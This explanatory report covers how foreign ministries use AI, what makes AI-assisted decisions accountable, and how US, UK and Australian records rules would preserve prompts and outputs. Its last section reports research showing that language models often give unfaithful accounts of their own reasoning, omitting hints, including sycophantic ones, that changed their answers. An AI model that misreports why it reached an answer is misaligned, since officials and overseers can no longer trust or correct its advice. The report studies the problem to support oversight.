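# Explaining AI-assisted foreign policy decisions so that they can be questioned and answered for

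## What AI does in foreign ministries and what an accountable decision requires

Foreign ministries use artificial intelligence (AI) to search, translate, summarise, sort and draft documents. Most of the newer tools rely on large language models, which are programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it. A diplomat types a request or uploads a file, and the text the tool produces goes into a briefing for a senior official or minister, who then decides whether to impose sanctions on a company, expel a diplomat, accept a clause in a treaty or tell citizens to leave a country. An AI-assisted decision is one that an official or minister takes after an AI system has found, selected, summarised, ranked or drafted some of the material behind it.

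Several groups have a claim to know why a foreign policy decision was made, from the minister who signs it to the person whose bank account it freezes. Foreign policy was hard to explain before AI because much of it depends on secret reporting and on bargaining positions that lose their value once the other side knows them. AI makes it harder. A minister can ask the person who wrote a briefing why it left out an important report. If a language model wrote the briefing, its answer to the same question may have little to do with what caused the omission.

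### What ministries use AI for

The fullest public figures come from the United States, where the volume of text explains much of AI's appeal. State Department staff wrote an average of 6,300 cables (formal written reports from diplomats) a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies, put $18.2 million into the department's AI work. The main product is StateChat, an internal chatbot. Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, reports that it grew from 150 early testers to 8,000 users in a five-month trial and more than 62,000 in June 2026, out of a workforce that the Fund puts at 80,000. StateChat is approved for sensitive but unclassified material, so secret reporting should stay outside it.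 It can draw on cables and internal reports, according to the State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), but the version consulted was compiled by a third party with ChatGPT, so this detail calls for some caution.

The department surveyed StateChat's users between 26 August and 26 September 2025. Of the 3,700 employees who began the questionnaire, 2,706 gave enough answers for analysis. Ninety per cent of regular users reported saving time, 96 per cent said they would recommend the tool, and the average reported saving was 1.6 hours a week per task. Regular users who saved no time cited the quality of the responses, the time they spent checking them, and poor integration with the systems they already used. Employees chose whether to take part, and those who liked the tool may well have been more willing to respond, so the percentages cannot be taken to represent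 the workforce. The department itself warned against drawing statistical inferences from the results.

The Technology Modernization Fund gives the same 96 per cent figure, reports an average saving of two hours a week, and projects a saving of nearly 2 million staff hours in 2026. If that projection is based on the survey, it is the kind of inference the department ruled out. An overseer would want to know whether StateChat's summaries were accurate and whether they changed anybody's mind, and hours saved are not evidence of either.

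The model behind StateChat has also changed. After President Trump directed agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using products from the AI company Anthropic, the department moved the chatbot from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) cites an internal document for the change. The switch also moved the chatbot's training data back to May 2024. A source told the outlet that the earlier version had training data from June 2025. An official who asked the same question about a foreign government in February and again in April could therefore have got answers based on data from different periods, and might not have known it.

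Besides StateChat, staff can use Google's assistant Gemini in a separate departmental workspace, and an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) recommends it. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that an October cable told staff to write "super intelligence" in place of AI in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, though not in legal language or historical records. Anyone searching the department's papers from late 2026 onwards will therefore need to search for both terms.

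British ministers have described a narrower use in written answers to Parliament about the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). In January 2025, West said in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2025) that officials used AI tools for information analysis and national security work, but that ministers did not use any of the department's own AI tools. In March, West acknowledged that officials might have used Microsoft's assistant Copilot to help draft replies to written parliamentary questions, which policy officials then review and ministers sign off. In a further answer that September, Malhotra (2025) said the uses included translation, document classification and data analysis for policy and consular teams.

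The firmest statement came on 22 April 2026, when Malhotra (2026) wrote in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* that AI tools routinely help with administrative tasks, subject research and putting information into standard templates, but "they are not used to draft policy advice". In June Malhotra added that Copilot was the only generative AI tool cleared for use in the department, and that all staff could use it. According to the FCDO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), printed in July, purpose-built Copilot agents and "AI-enabled triage" are already starting to make operations more effective.

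Read strictly, these answers are consistent, because neither a reply to a member of parliament nor research is policy advice. But advice to a minister consists largely of research into what has happened, what the other government wants and what worked last time. If an official takes all of that from Copilot and then writes the recommendation unaided, they have kept to the April line, but AI has still shaped the advice. Malhotra did not describe any check on where staff draw the line. Evidence commissioned by the FCDO itself is also cautious about using AI for research. *Exploring the Utility of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Tools* (Avis, 2026) reports a pilot that tried three kinds of AI tool on nineteen pieces of evidence work for development and diplomacy. The tools showed promise in the early stages of research but were of limited use on complex questions with many parts. Such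 results date quickly as models improve, but foreign ministries mostly deal with questions of that kind.

Germany builds more of its tools in-house. The federal government decided in 2021 to start data labs in its ministries, and sixteen existed by 2022. Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026) transcribes a panel in Delhi where Raphael Leuner, a data scientist in the Foreign Office's lab, described them. The lab began by linking data held by separate institutions, and since ChatGPT appeared it has worked mostly on AI tools. Leuner argued that this arrangement is faster, because the old kind of government IT project took two years and a huge team, while a lab inside the ministry sits close to the diplomats who will use the tool. Digital Watch's summary of the session also mentions the analysis of large document collections for negotiations and a decision to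 concentrate on open-source technology. That decision matters for explanation because a ministry that runs an openly available model on its own machines can keep a copy of the exact version that produced a given summary. The State Department, by contrast, lost access to Claude on its platform within weeks of a presidential order.

South Korea has announced the most ambitious plan of the four. *Full-Scale Launch of "AI in Diplomacy"* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, May 2025) sets out a three-year project that would start with assistant AI for routine tasks and expand to "strategic AI for decision-making" and services for the public, all on a private cloud inside the ministry's network. *LG CNS Wins 30 Billion Won 'Ministry of Foreign Affairs AI Platform'* (Yeon, 2025) puts the contract at about 30 billion won. One planned service would watch for surges in searches on a topic, collect domestic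 and foreign data about it, and immediately generate a report on the issue and the countries involved. Such a system would help determine which events officials look at, whereas a summarising tool works on what they have already chosen to read.

The United States is moving in a similar direction. MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* reports that the State Department plans to move towards systems in which several specialised AI agents complete complex workflows together. From outside the department, the Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) goes further, calling for negotiation modelling and predictive dashboards across the department. It also recommends making promotion depend on AI literacy and successful use of AI, which would give officers another reason not to reject an AI tool's output.

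### How a summary can shape a decision that a person signs

Suppose a foreign government detains two citizens of another country, whose embassy sends home sixty cables over a fortnight. The minister at home must choose between expelling the foreign ambassador and opening quiet talks, and an official asks an AI tool for a one-page summary of the cables. Fifty-eight of them describe public hostility, and two report that a deputy minister has hinted privately that the detainees might be released. The summary covers the hostility and leaves out the hints. The official checks several sentences against the cables, finds them all correct, and sends the summary to the minister, who reads it and signs the expulsion order.

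A human made the decision, and every sentence in the summary was true, but the minister might have chosen talks if the summary had included the two cables. The official's check could catch an invented fact but not a missing one, because finding the omission means reading all sixty cables, which the official used the tool to avoid. A tired junior diplomat could have made the same mistake, but only once, on one desk, and could say something afterwards about why. If a tool tends to drop rare reports in favour of frequent ones, it may do so on thousands of desks on the same day.

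Rankings have a similar effect. An official who takes the first ten names from a ranked list of candidates for sanctions may never consider the eleventh. Ministries already use AI for selection and sorting, though the public examples are administrative. In June 2025 the State Department told staff that it would use StateChat to pick members of the panels that decide on diplomats' promotions, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff* (2025). In Britain, every email to the FCDO's correspondence mailbox goes first to an automated tool, according to the ministry's published record of the system.

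### What makes a decision accountable

Accountability, as Mark Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), requires someone who acts (the actor) to explain and justify their conduct to a particular person or body (the forum). The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens proposed this narrow meaning because people use the word for almost anything good in government. He complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about the European Union, but the definition fits any public body.

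If the minister in the example gives a speech defending the expulsion, that alone is not accountability, because no forum can question the explanation. A parliamentary committee is such a forum, but the minister must feel obliged to account to it for the decision, not free to offer whatever story suits. The committee must be able to ask about the sixty cables and to say that the decision was bad. Bovens agrees with those who say that accountability also requires a possible sanction, even if the forum never uses it. He prefers the word "consequences", because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but can still get a wrong put right, and because forums often judge an actor favourably and may even reward them. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity.

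This definition requires more than publishing information. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability, which gives forums information to examine but doesn't require anyone in particular to examine it. A ministry that lists its AI tools on a website has been transparent, but it has not yet answered to anyone for a decision.

Forums also have trouble finding the right actor, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Many officials work on a policy, some of them leave, and an organisation's conduct often comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". AI involves more parties, including the supplier that trained the model, the team that connected it to the diplomatic cables and the official who worded the request. The program itself is not an actor in Bovens's sense, because it has no duty to give an account and no forum can impose consequences on it. Responsibility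 for what it contributed has to rest with people or with the ministry as an organisation.

Accountability requires an explanation of the model's mistakes even when a minister takes the blame for them. Under what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, the person at the top answers to outsiders for everything below, so it seems right that a minister should take the blame for software's mistakes as for those of junior staff. But a forum must also be able to question whether the information it gets is adequate, and "I take full responsibility" does not explain why two cables went missing. Bovens also judges accountability arrangements partly by whether institutions learn from them, and a minister can resign over the expulsion while the tool goes on dropping rare reports from its summaries.

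Contestability is a separate requirement, meaning the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered by someone with the power to change it. Accountability can exist without it. For example, a committee can question and censure a minister over a sanctions list while a person listed by mistake remains on it. To contest the listing, that person needs notice of the decision, enough of the reasons to argue against them, somewhere to make the argument, and a reviewer who can remove the name.

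### Explaining the output, explaining the decision, justifying the decision

When a committee asks why the minister expelled the ambassador, it could be asking any of three questions, and a ministry can answer one well without answering the others.

An explanation of the model's output gives the reasons the tool produced the text it did. In the example, it would include why the summary left out the two cables. Perhaps the search step never retrieved them, or the word "tensions" in the official's request steered the tool towards hostility, or the model gave most space to whatever appeared most often. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually changed the output. In principle, people can test this by rewording the request, running the tool again and checking whether the hints appear. The version of the State Department playbook compiled with ChatGPT lists "Explainable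 and Interpretable" among seven qualities against which evaluators assessed StateChat. A general assessment like this may be a good reason to buy or release a tool, but it doesn't explain why a particular summary came out as it did.

An explanation of the human decision covers what the minister read, what advisers recommended, who objected and which consideration was decisive. The minister may give this explanation honestly and still get it wrong by leaving something out. "There was no sign that they would release our people" truthfully reports what the minister believed, but only someone who compares the tool's output with the cables will discover that the belief was false and where it came from. The explanation of the decision can therefore depend on the explanation of the output, and a forum that hears only from the minister may never learn that there was more to ask.

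A justification offers reasons why the decision was right or lawful, whether or not those reasons produced it. International law may permit a state to expel an ambassador without giving any reason, so the expulsion can be fully justified in law without any explanation of why the state did it. Justifications are also easy to write after the event. Lawyers do so routinely, and a language model will write a fluent one for either side of a case. Bovens's definition requires both explanation and justification, and later literature also treats causes as part of accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who says accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as well as applying standards to the conduct and the reasons given. A forum that accepts a justification in place of an explanation may therefore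 judge the decision on reasons that played no part in it.

### Who needs an explanation, and of what

Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and observes that each asks for different information and applies different standards. He calls this the problem of many eyes. For foreign policy, it is more useful to distinguish five audiences by what each is allowed to see and what it can do with that knowledge.

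| Audience | What it needs to know | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, up to the minister | Which sources the tool searched and which it passed over, how a colleague worded the request, where the output is doubtful | Reject or correct the output before the decision |
| Overseers with access to secrets (some legislators, inspectors and judges) | The whole decision record: prompts, outputs, sources, model version, human edits and approvals | Test the ministry's account, criticise it, and in some cases compel a change |
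| The public | That AI played a part and what kind of part, who took the decision, and the main reasons | Argue, protest and vote |
| Other states | Whether a person with authority intended the act, what prompted it, and what would reverse it | Answer in proportion and avoid misreading an error as a threat |
| Affected people | The allegations and evidence that counted against them, whether AI output contributed, and who can change the decision | Rebut the case and ask for reconsideration |

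Only the officials receive an explanation while the decision is still open, so it must be short enough to use in a crisis and specific enough to make them reconsider. They also face automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The overseers can see the most, but they still face what the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the double black box, in which government secrecy surrounds AI systems whose workings are opaque even to their users.

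Other states and affected people fit Bovens's scheme least well. A foreign government can impose consequences within hours, by expelling an ambassador in response, yet the minister may owe it little or no explanation. Any explanation it gets is likely to be part of a negotiation. Bovens describes political accountability as a chain in which civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to voters. Affected people are often foreigners, and a foreign businessman on a sanctions list has no place in that chain. The right to contest the decision may be his only way to hold the ministry to account, but the evidence he would need is often what the ministry most wants to keep secret.

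A ministry that must explain a decision to five audiences will be tempted to give each a different account. It may fairly tell some of them less than others. But it misleads the public if it says that analysts compiled a sanctions list and lets people assume that no machine was involved, while telling a closed committee that a model ranked the names. Ministries can avoid this most easily by keeping a record of each decision and writing every account from it.

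## Recording what the AI contributed

Ministries already file the memos that ministers sign and the cables behind them. But when an AI model does part of the work between the cables and the memo, those files may not show why the memo recommended what it did.

Soldiers from two neighbouring states exchange fire across a disputed border, and four of them die. In a third country's foreign ministry, the desk officer (the official who follows that region) has 40 cables about the incident and an hour to advise the minister. She gives the cables to the ministry's chatbot and asks it to summarise them and rank three responses: publicly condemning the larger state, privately offering to mediate, and halting arms exports to both. The chatbot ranks condemnation first and adds a note that mediation was a close second. She copies the ranking into a memo but leaves out the note, and her head of department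 approves the memo. The minister condemns the larger state, which then refuses to deal with the minister's diplomats. A year later, a parliamentary committee asks why nobody tried mediation.

### What a decision record contains

To answer the committee, the ministry needs a decision record, which is enough stored material to reconstruct how the decision was made. Besides the memo and the cables, the record includes the prompt, the system instructions, a list of the documents the tool retrieved, the model's version and settings, its output, the edits people made, and the name of whoever approved the result.

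The prompt shows what the officer asked the model. Suppose she asked it to rank the responses by how clearly they would show support for the smaller state, but her memo presents the ranking as a judgement about which response would work best. Only the prompt would reveal the discrepancy. The record needs to include the whole conversation, since a chatbot's answer depends on earlier messages as well as the latest one. But an officer who expects a committee to read every question may stop asking naive ones, or may ask them on a personal phone, which leaves the ministry with no record and a security problem.

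System instructions are standing directions that the ministry or its supplier gives the model before a user types anything. If they limit every answer to one page or favour recent cables, they could explain an omission that the officer's own prompt would not. Storing them takes little space, because the ministry needs only one dated copy of each version, not one per conversation. But a foreign government that obtained the instructions could word its messages to suit the tool.

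A list of retrieved documents shows what material the model was given. The officer supplied 40 cables, but many tools search a collection and pass only the closest matches to the model, so it may have received only 25. The list helps a later reader tell whether an error came from the search or the model. The ministry can store reference numbers instead of copies, provided the cables stay on file unaltered. Even the numbers are sensitive if they reveal that the ministry had a report from inside a particular meeting.

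An investigator who has the model's version and settings can run the request again. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. One rerun may not reproduce the original text, but twenty would show whether condemnation usually comes first or whether the order was close to random. Once the supplier has withdrawn the model, knowing the version helps little unless the ministry runs its own copy. Secrecy matters less for these details, though an attacker who knows the exact version can practise on a copy.

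If a ministry could keep only one of these items, it should probably keep the output, because it may be impossible to regenerate. In the border case, the words "close second" appear only in the output. The output also summarizes 40 secret cables on one page, so a thief would learn more from it than from most of the individual cables.

Comparing the output with the memo shows what people changed, including the officer's decision to drop the note about mediation. Officials will be most reluctant to keep a record of these edits. If every edit is recorded under the officer's name, but accepting the model's text is not, a cautious officer has a reason to accept the text. The approver's name and the time of approval are much easier to keep, but they mean little without a note of what the approver saw. The head of department read a memo that clearly favored one option and had no reason to ask about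 the second-best.

### Keeping a record and letting people see it

A model's output depends on the prompt, the data and the programming together. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) concludes from this that the public is entitled to know all three, just as it is entitled to know which people helped shape a policy. The premise is sound, but for foreign policy it better supports a duty to keep all three than a right for everyone to read them. A ministry could keep the officer's prompt for thirty years and show it only to a closed committee.

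The duty to preserve records, which determines what still exists a year later, is separate from the right of access, which determines who can see it. A government may keep secret files for decades without letting the public read them, and it may lawfully delete a chat log that anyone could have requested a month earlier. Comparisons between countries can easily confuse the two, because the main American document of 2026 on government AI records deals with preservation and the main British one deals with access.

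### The US memo of August 2026

Archivists don't want to keep everything because so many people use AI. An official put the number of AI users across the US government at more than 3.4 million in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), which regulates what federal agencies keep, responded with *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. William Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, sent it to agencies on 21 August.

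According to NARA, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Under the Federal Records Act, an item is a record only if an agency made or received it in the course of public business and preserved it, or has good reason to, as evidence of what the government did or for the information it contains. For AI material, NARA tells agencies to consider whether they used it for official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, built it into their systems, controlled it, or need it for some other legal or business purpose. NARA does not say how many of these factors are enough, and it leaves the judgement mainly to each agency.

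The officer's ranking seems to pass NARA's general test, since a decision relied on it. In its narrower examples, however, NARA treats prompts and outputs as likely records if someone captured and saved them in an agency system and they served an official purpose. The officer copied the ranking and closed the window without saving her prompt. On a strict reading, the prompt is not a record because nobody saved it, so nobody was required to save it.

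But the Act itself requires agencies to make records that adequately document their decisions, as well as to preserve the ones they have, and NARA quotes that duty near the start of the memo. In a critique published a month later, *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue that agencies in effect insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. The border case supports their argument, because Congress could obtain every record the department held and still not learn what the officer had asked.

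Text on a supplier's platform raises the same difficulty. According to NARA, an agency has not necessarily "received" what ChatGPT or Claude passively stores unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it officially. If the officer had worked on a supplier's website, the supplier might hold the only copy of the note about mediation, for as long as the account's settings keep it.

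An internal tool such as StateChat would probably keep the text under the department's control, but it would then matter whether the tool's audit trail, a log of queries and results, counts as a federal record. NARA says that keeping the log inside the AI system does not by itself make it a record, and that a log an employee turns on as a personal memory aid is likely to be a personal file. In one of NARA's examples, an employee researching a white paper changes topic and never saves, shares or uses the tool's output, so the output is probably not a record. In another, a security department suspects an employee of misusing resources and captures and uses the log of that person's AI activity in its investigation, which makes the log a record.

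Both scenarios are easy, and NARA does not work through the harder case between them, where an employee uses the answer but never saves the exchange. That case may well be the most common in a ministry. The second scenario is also of little help to the committee, because its inquiry could turn the officer's log into a record only if the log still existed when the inquiry began.

NARA recognises that a prompt can be evidence. It suggests that an agency may require staff who handle freedom of information requests to keep the prompts they use to search files, because the agency may later have to describe the search in a formal declaration. The same reasoning would apply to a search of diplomatic cables before a decision on a border incident, though a court is unlikely to demand a declaration about that search.

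Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* reported that uses of commercial programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT are likely not to count as records. NARA's exclusion is narrower and covers only the commercial software itself, unless an agency has significantly modified it. An agency therefore need not keep a copy of a commercial model, and usually couldn't. It must still apply the ordinary tests for federal records to what staff typed into the model and what they got out of it.

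### When an agency may destroy an intermediary record

Material that does count as a record may still be kept only briefly. Under the memo, agencies may destroy an intermediary record, meaning one used to create a later record, once the later record exists. Taken alone, that rule would allow the officer to save her prompt and the model's output in the morning and delete both when she finished her own memo at noon.

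The memo summarises a stricter rule, NARA's *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023). Under that schedule, an intermediary record must exist solely to create a later one, and the agency must not need it to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". If the agency still has a business use for the item after finishing the final document, it must keep the item until that use ends. The memo leaves out both the condition about decisions and the longer retention period.

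NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* classifies database queries that staff run to produce a later report as intermediary, and the officer's prompt sounds much like one of these. But early versions are not intermediary if they contain information showing how a decision was made that is missing from the final record. The note that mediation came a close second fits that description well. If the output is a record at all, the full schedule gives the department good reason to keep it, but an officer who had read only the memo could delete it in good faith.

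The memo covers agencies, but many of the largest foreign policy decisions are ultimately made in the White House. Two House Democrats have pressed for records of the president's own AI use, which may have to be preserved as presidential records (Dille, 2026, *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*).

### Britain and Australia

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates freedom of information in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its guidance of 22 October 2026, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, is mostly about members of the public who use AI to write their requests, but it also covers officials' use of AI. If staff use AI for work, freedom of information law applies to their prompts and the tool's output, provided the authority holds them. If the tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the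 authority must search the tool. It cannot withhold the text merely because the model got something wrong, though other exemptions may still allow a refusal.

This is clearer than the American position on stored chats, but it covers only access to records that still exist. If a ministry's chatbot deletes conversations after 90 days, the ministry may have no record of them after that. The ICO does advise authorities to move official information from the AI tool into a corporate records system with suitable retention periods. Preservation rules, which predate chatbots, govern how long those periods should be.

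Those rules are in the *Code of Practice on the management of records* (2021), which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport issued under section 46 of the Freedom of Information Act. Authorities should keep information for as long as it has value, including for accountability, and must be able to establish who created it and when. The code also covers information that another body holds on an authority's behalf, so storing a chat on a supplier's server does not by itself exempt it. Staff may routinely destroy ephemeral material such as trivial emails. The authority must be able to explain why it no longer holds something, either from a record of the destruction or from its written policy.

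The code does not say whether a prompt is closer to a trivial email or to evidence. When asked what guidance public bodies had on storing AI-generated data, Clark (2025), a technology minister, confirmed in *Public Sector* that the code applies to government use of AI. Clark added that whether and how long departments keep the material would vary with the technology used. This is an odd basis for retention, since the officer's prompt matters because a minister acted on the answer, whatever software the officer used.

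In a position statement updated in September 2026, the National Archives of Australia treats all AI-generated content that agencies create or receive as Commonwealth records. Agencies therefore seldom have to ask whether something is a record, the question that takes up half the American memo, and can go straight to how long to keep it. They must keep an AI assistant's output if it supports an important document, concerns a high-risk or sensitive matter, or helps officials reach a decision. The larger the output's part in a decision, the more likely it is that the agency should also keep the prompts and inputs.

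By contrast, the National Archives of Australia considers chat logs generally low in value and wants agencies to purge them routinely, after giving staff enough time to copy out anything that matters. It asks agencies to weigh the sensitivity of the logs, the cost of storage and the harm a leak could do against the convenience of finding old sessions. It also warns that some common assistants keep logs permanently unless someone changes the settings. Routine purging seems right for a foreign ministry, because a complete log of every diplomat's questions would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service, and most of it wouldn't explain any decision.

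The weakness is that the user has to select what to keep. If an assistant cannot export a conversation, the officer has to copy the prompt and inputs by hand, even though she has only an hour. Under the Australian advice, agencies may also need to keep instructions, source data, system logs and configuration details when an AI system makes decisions or produces material that staff use to make decisions with little oversight. For AI agents, which plan and act with some independence, the archivists see a greater need to keep instructions and activity logs but have not yet written specific guidance.

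### The forty cables a year later

The entries below assume that officials in each country do only what the published rules require, that each ministry's chatbot deletes conversations after 90 days, and that nobody requests the papers or opens an inquiry before then. The entries are judgements about how the rules would apply, since none of the three bodies has ruled on such a case.

| Item | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
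|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Probably gone, because nobody saved it in an agency system | Survives if the ministry saw value in it for accountability | Probably survives, because the ranking influenced a decision |
| System instructions | Probably survive if the ministry wrote them, as code or documentation | Depends on the ministry's own retention policy | Uncertain for a general assistant, likelier for a system built to inform decisions |
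| List of cables the model read | Probably gone with the log, though the cables survive | Same as the prompt | Probably survives as context for the output |
| Model version and settings | General documents about the platform survive, but perhaps not the settings used that day | Depends on the ministry's own retention policy | Survive if staff saved them with the output |
| Full output, with the note on mediation | Should survive under the full schedule if it counts as a record, but may not under the memo's summary | Should be in the corporate system, if staff followed the ICO's advice | Survives |
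| The officer's edits | Visible only if the output survives | Visible only if the output survives | Visible by comparing output and memo |
| Memo and approver's name | Survive | Survive | Survive |

On the less favourable American reading, the committee would have the memo and all 40 cables. It could debate whether condemnation was wise, but it would not learn that the model had ranked the responses by how much support they showed, or that mediation had nearly won. On the more favourable reading, it would also find the note, though perhaps not the prompt that explains the ranking.

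In Britain, a request from an outsider in the first 90 days would have obliged the ministry to search the chatbot. According to the records code, authorities can be charged if they destroy records to prevent disclosure. The requester might still have received nothing, but someone other than the officer would have learned of the conversation while it still existed.

The committee would get closest to an answer from the Australian file, but even then nobody may be able to rerun the request. None of the three sets of rules expressly requires staff to record which version of a general-purpose assistant produced an answer. Software could record the version automatically, along with the system instructions in force and the list of cables retrieved. A ministry could also have the tool file the whole exchange whenever an officer moves its text into advice for a minister, and delete all other exchanges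 on schedule. Officers could then explore ideas privately, and the record would not depend on an officer remembering to save her prompt when she has only an hour for 40 cables. The tool would still not file the exchange if an officer read the ranking and typed out the same order herself.

### Finding the decisions that AI influenced

Unlike the committee in the invented case, a real committee may not know that a model was involved, and even a perfect record is of little use to people who don't know to ask for it. In April 2026 a British defence minister told Parliament that Ministry of Defence officials may use approved AI tools to help draft policy and legislation, though they remain responsible for finalising and approving the result (Pollard, 2026, *Ministry of Defence*). On the same day Malhotra told Parliament that the Foreign Office did not use AI to draft policy advice. In November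 a freedom of information request established that the Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*).

Without a central register or a searchable label, the ministry would struggle to tell a select committee how many policy papers contain AI-drafted text and which ones. If one model turned out to have a consistent fault, investigators would have trouble finding the other papers it had affected. A right of access doesn't solve this, because requesters can't obtain a list that doesn't exist. The individual files may still be good, as some officials may save their prompts carefully.

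Labelling the document would take less work than keeping a register. Australia's Department of Finance tells staff to disclose AI use when AI content significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. One sentence disclosing AI use on the border memo would have prompted the head of department to ask what else the model had written and, a year later, the committee to ask for the output. But the disclosure would still have depended on what the officer considered significant, and someone who has read summaries of 40 cables and agreed with the ranking may sincerely regard the advice as her own.

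## Getting reasons from the model and testing whether they are true

A good decision record shows what a model received and what it wrote. To learn which parts of the input affected the output, someone has to ask the model for its reasons or find them by experiment.

In a hypothetical case, a ministry suspects two foreign diplomats of buying military secrets. An officer gives a language model a file of thirty documents and asks whether the government should expel the diplomats. The model recommends expulsion and cites an intercepted message in which one diplomat offers money to a defence official. Before the minister signs the expulsion order, an adviser hears that the intelligence service is unsure whether the message is genuine. The adviser wants to know whether the model would have recommended expulsion without the message.

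### Asking the model why

The quickest way to get a reason from the model is to ask for one. The officer types "Why did you recommend expulsion?" and the model replies that the message shows an attempt to buy secrets, which no host government can tolerate. A language model produces this reply as it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation. Nothing in that process ensures that the reply describes the computation that produced the recommendation, so it may be only a plausible guess at why somebody would recommend expulsion based on this file.

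Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether models have inside knowledge of what drives their outputs. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour, using the same data the other had been trained on. A model with private access to the causes of its outputs should have predicted itself better than the other model could, but neither did. The experiment covers only two small models and earlier results were mixed, but it gives the adviser no reason to trust a model's account of itself above a competent outsider's guess. The researchers also trained models to write free-form explanations of their behaviour. These explanations helped weak models predict what the explained model would do, but misled stronger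 ones because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text is more likely to give the real reason than anything the model writes afterwards, because the model draws on it to produce the answer. It can still go wrong in two ways, both described in a prompt from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026). It may include a reason that played no part, for example by citing the intercepted message when the message made no difference, or it may leave out something that did, such as the country's reputation for espionage.

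The wording of the request probably matters too. The default instruction in Hase and Potts's prompts is "Make sure your reasoning supports your final answer choice", which is closer to requesting a justification than an explanation. An officer who asks for "a recommendation with supporting arguments" makes much the same request.

### Experiments with planted hints

Nobody can directly observe what caused a model's answer, so researchers introduce a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

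*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the broadest such experiment, which tested twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the rate at which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did, so a ministry can't assume that the largest model gives the fullest account.

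Some kinds of hint appeared in the model's working less often than others. Sycophancy hints, which suggest an answer for the model to agree with, appeared in 53.9 per cent of the cases where they had an effect. An officer who writes "we are minded to expel them, please assess" has given such a hint. If Young's average held for diplomatic files, the model's working would omit the officer's preference in nearly half of the cases where that preference had changed the recommendation.

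Young also searched reasoning models' working and final answers for keywords acknowledging the hint. These appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the working but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user, but a keyword count can't establish that, because long working has more room for any given word than a short answer does. Still, most officers read only the answer, so the lower figure is the relevant one for them.

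All these rates depend on the method used to classify the cases. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on sycophancy hints two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A five-point gap between two models therefore means little, but the fifty-point gap between the best and worst models is too wide for the choice of method to explain.

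Reasoning models do seem to be an improvement on earlier ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than ordinary models do, even after allowing for false positives. But in 2026 the State Department moved StateChat to GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. The omissions of reasoning models can also follow an odd pattern. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and reported 94.6 per cent of the hints that pushed it towards a mistake but fewer than 2 per cent of those that helped it.

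*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning from runs in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning was 96 per cent as similar as in runs that gave the same answer, and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly when its answer did. On this evidence, a page of careful reasoning about the two diplomats might fit "expel" and "wait" equally well, and the adviser would learn little from it about why the model chose one over the other.

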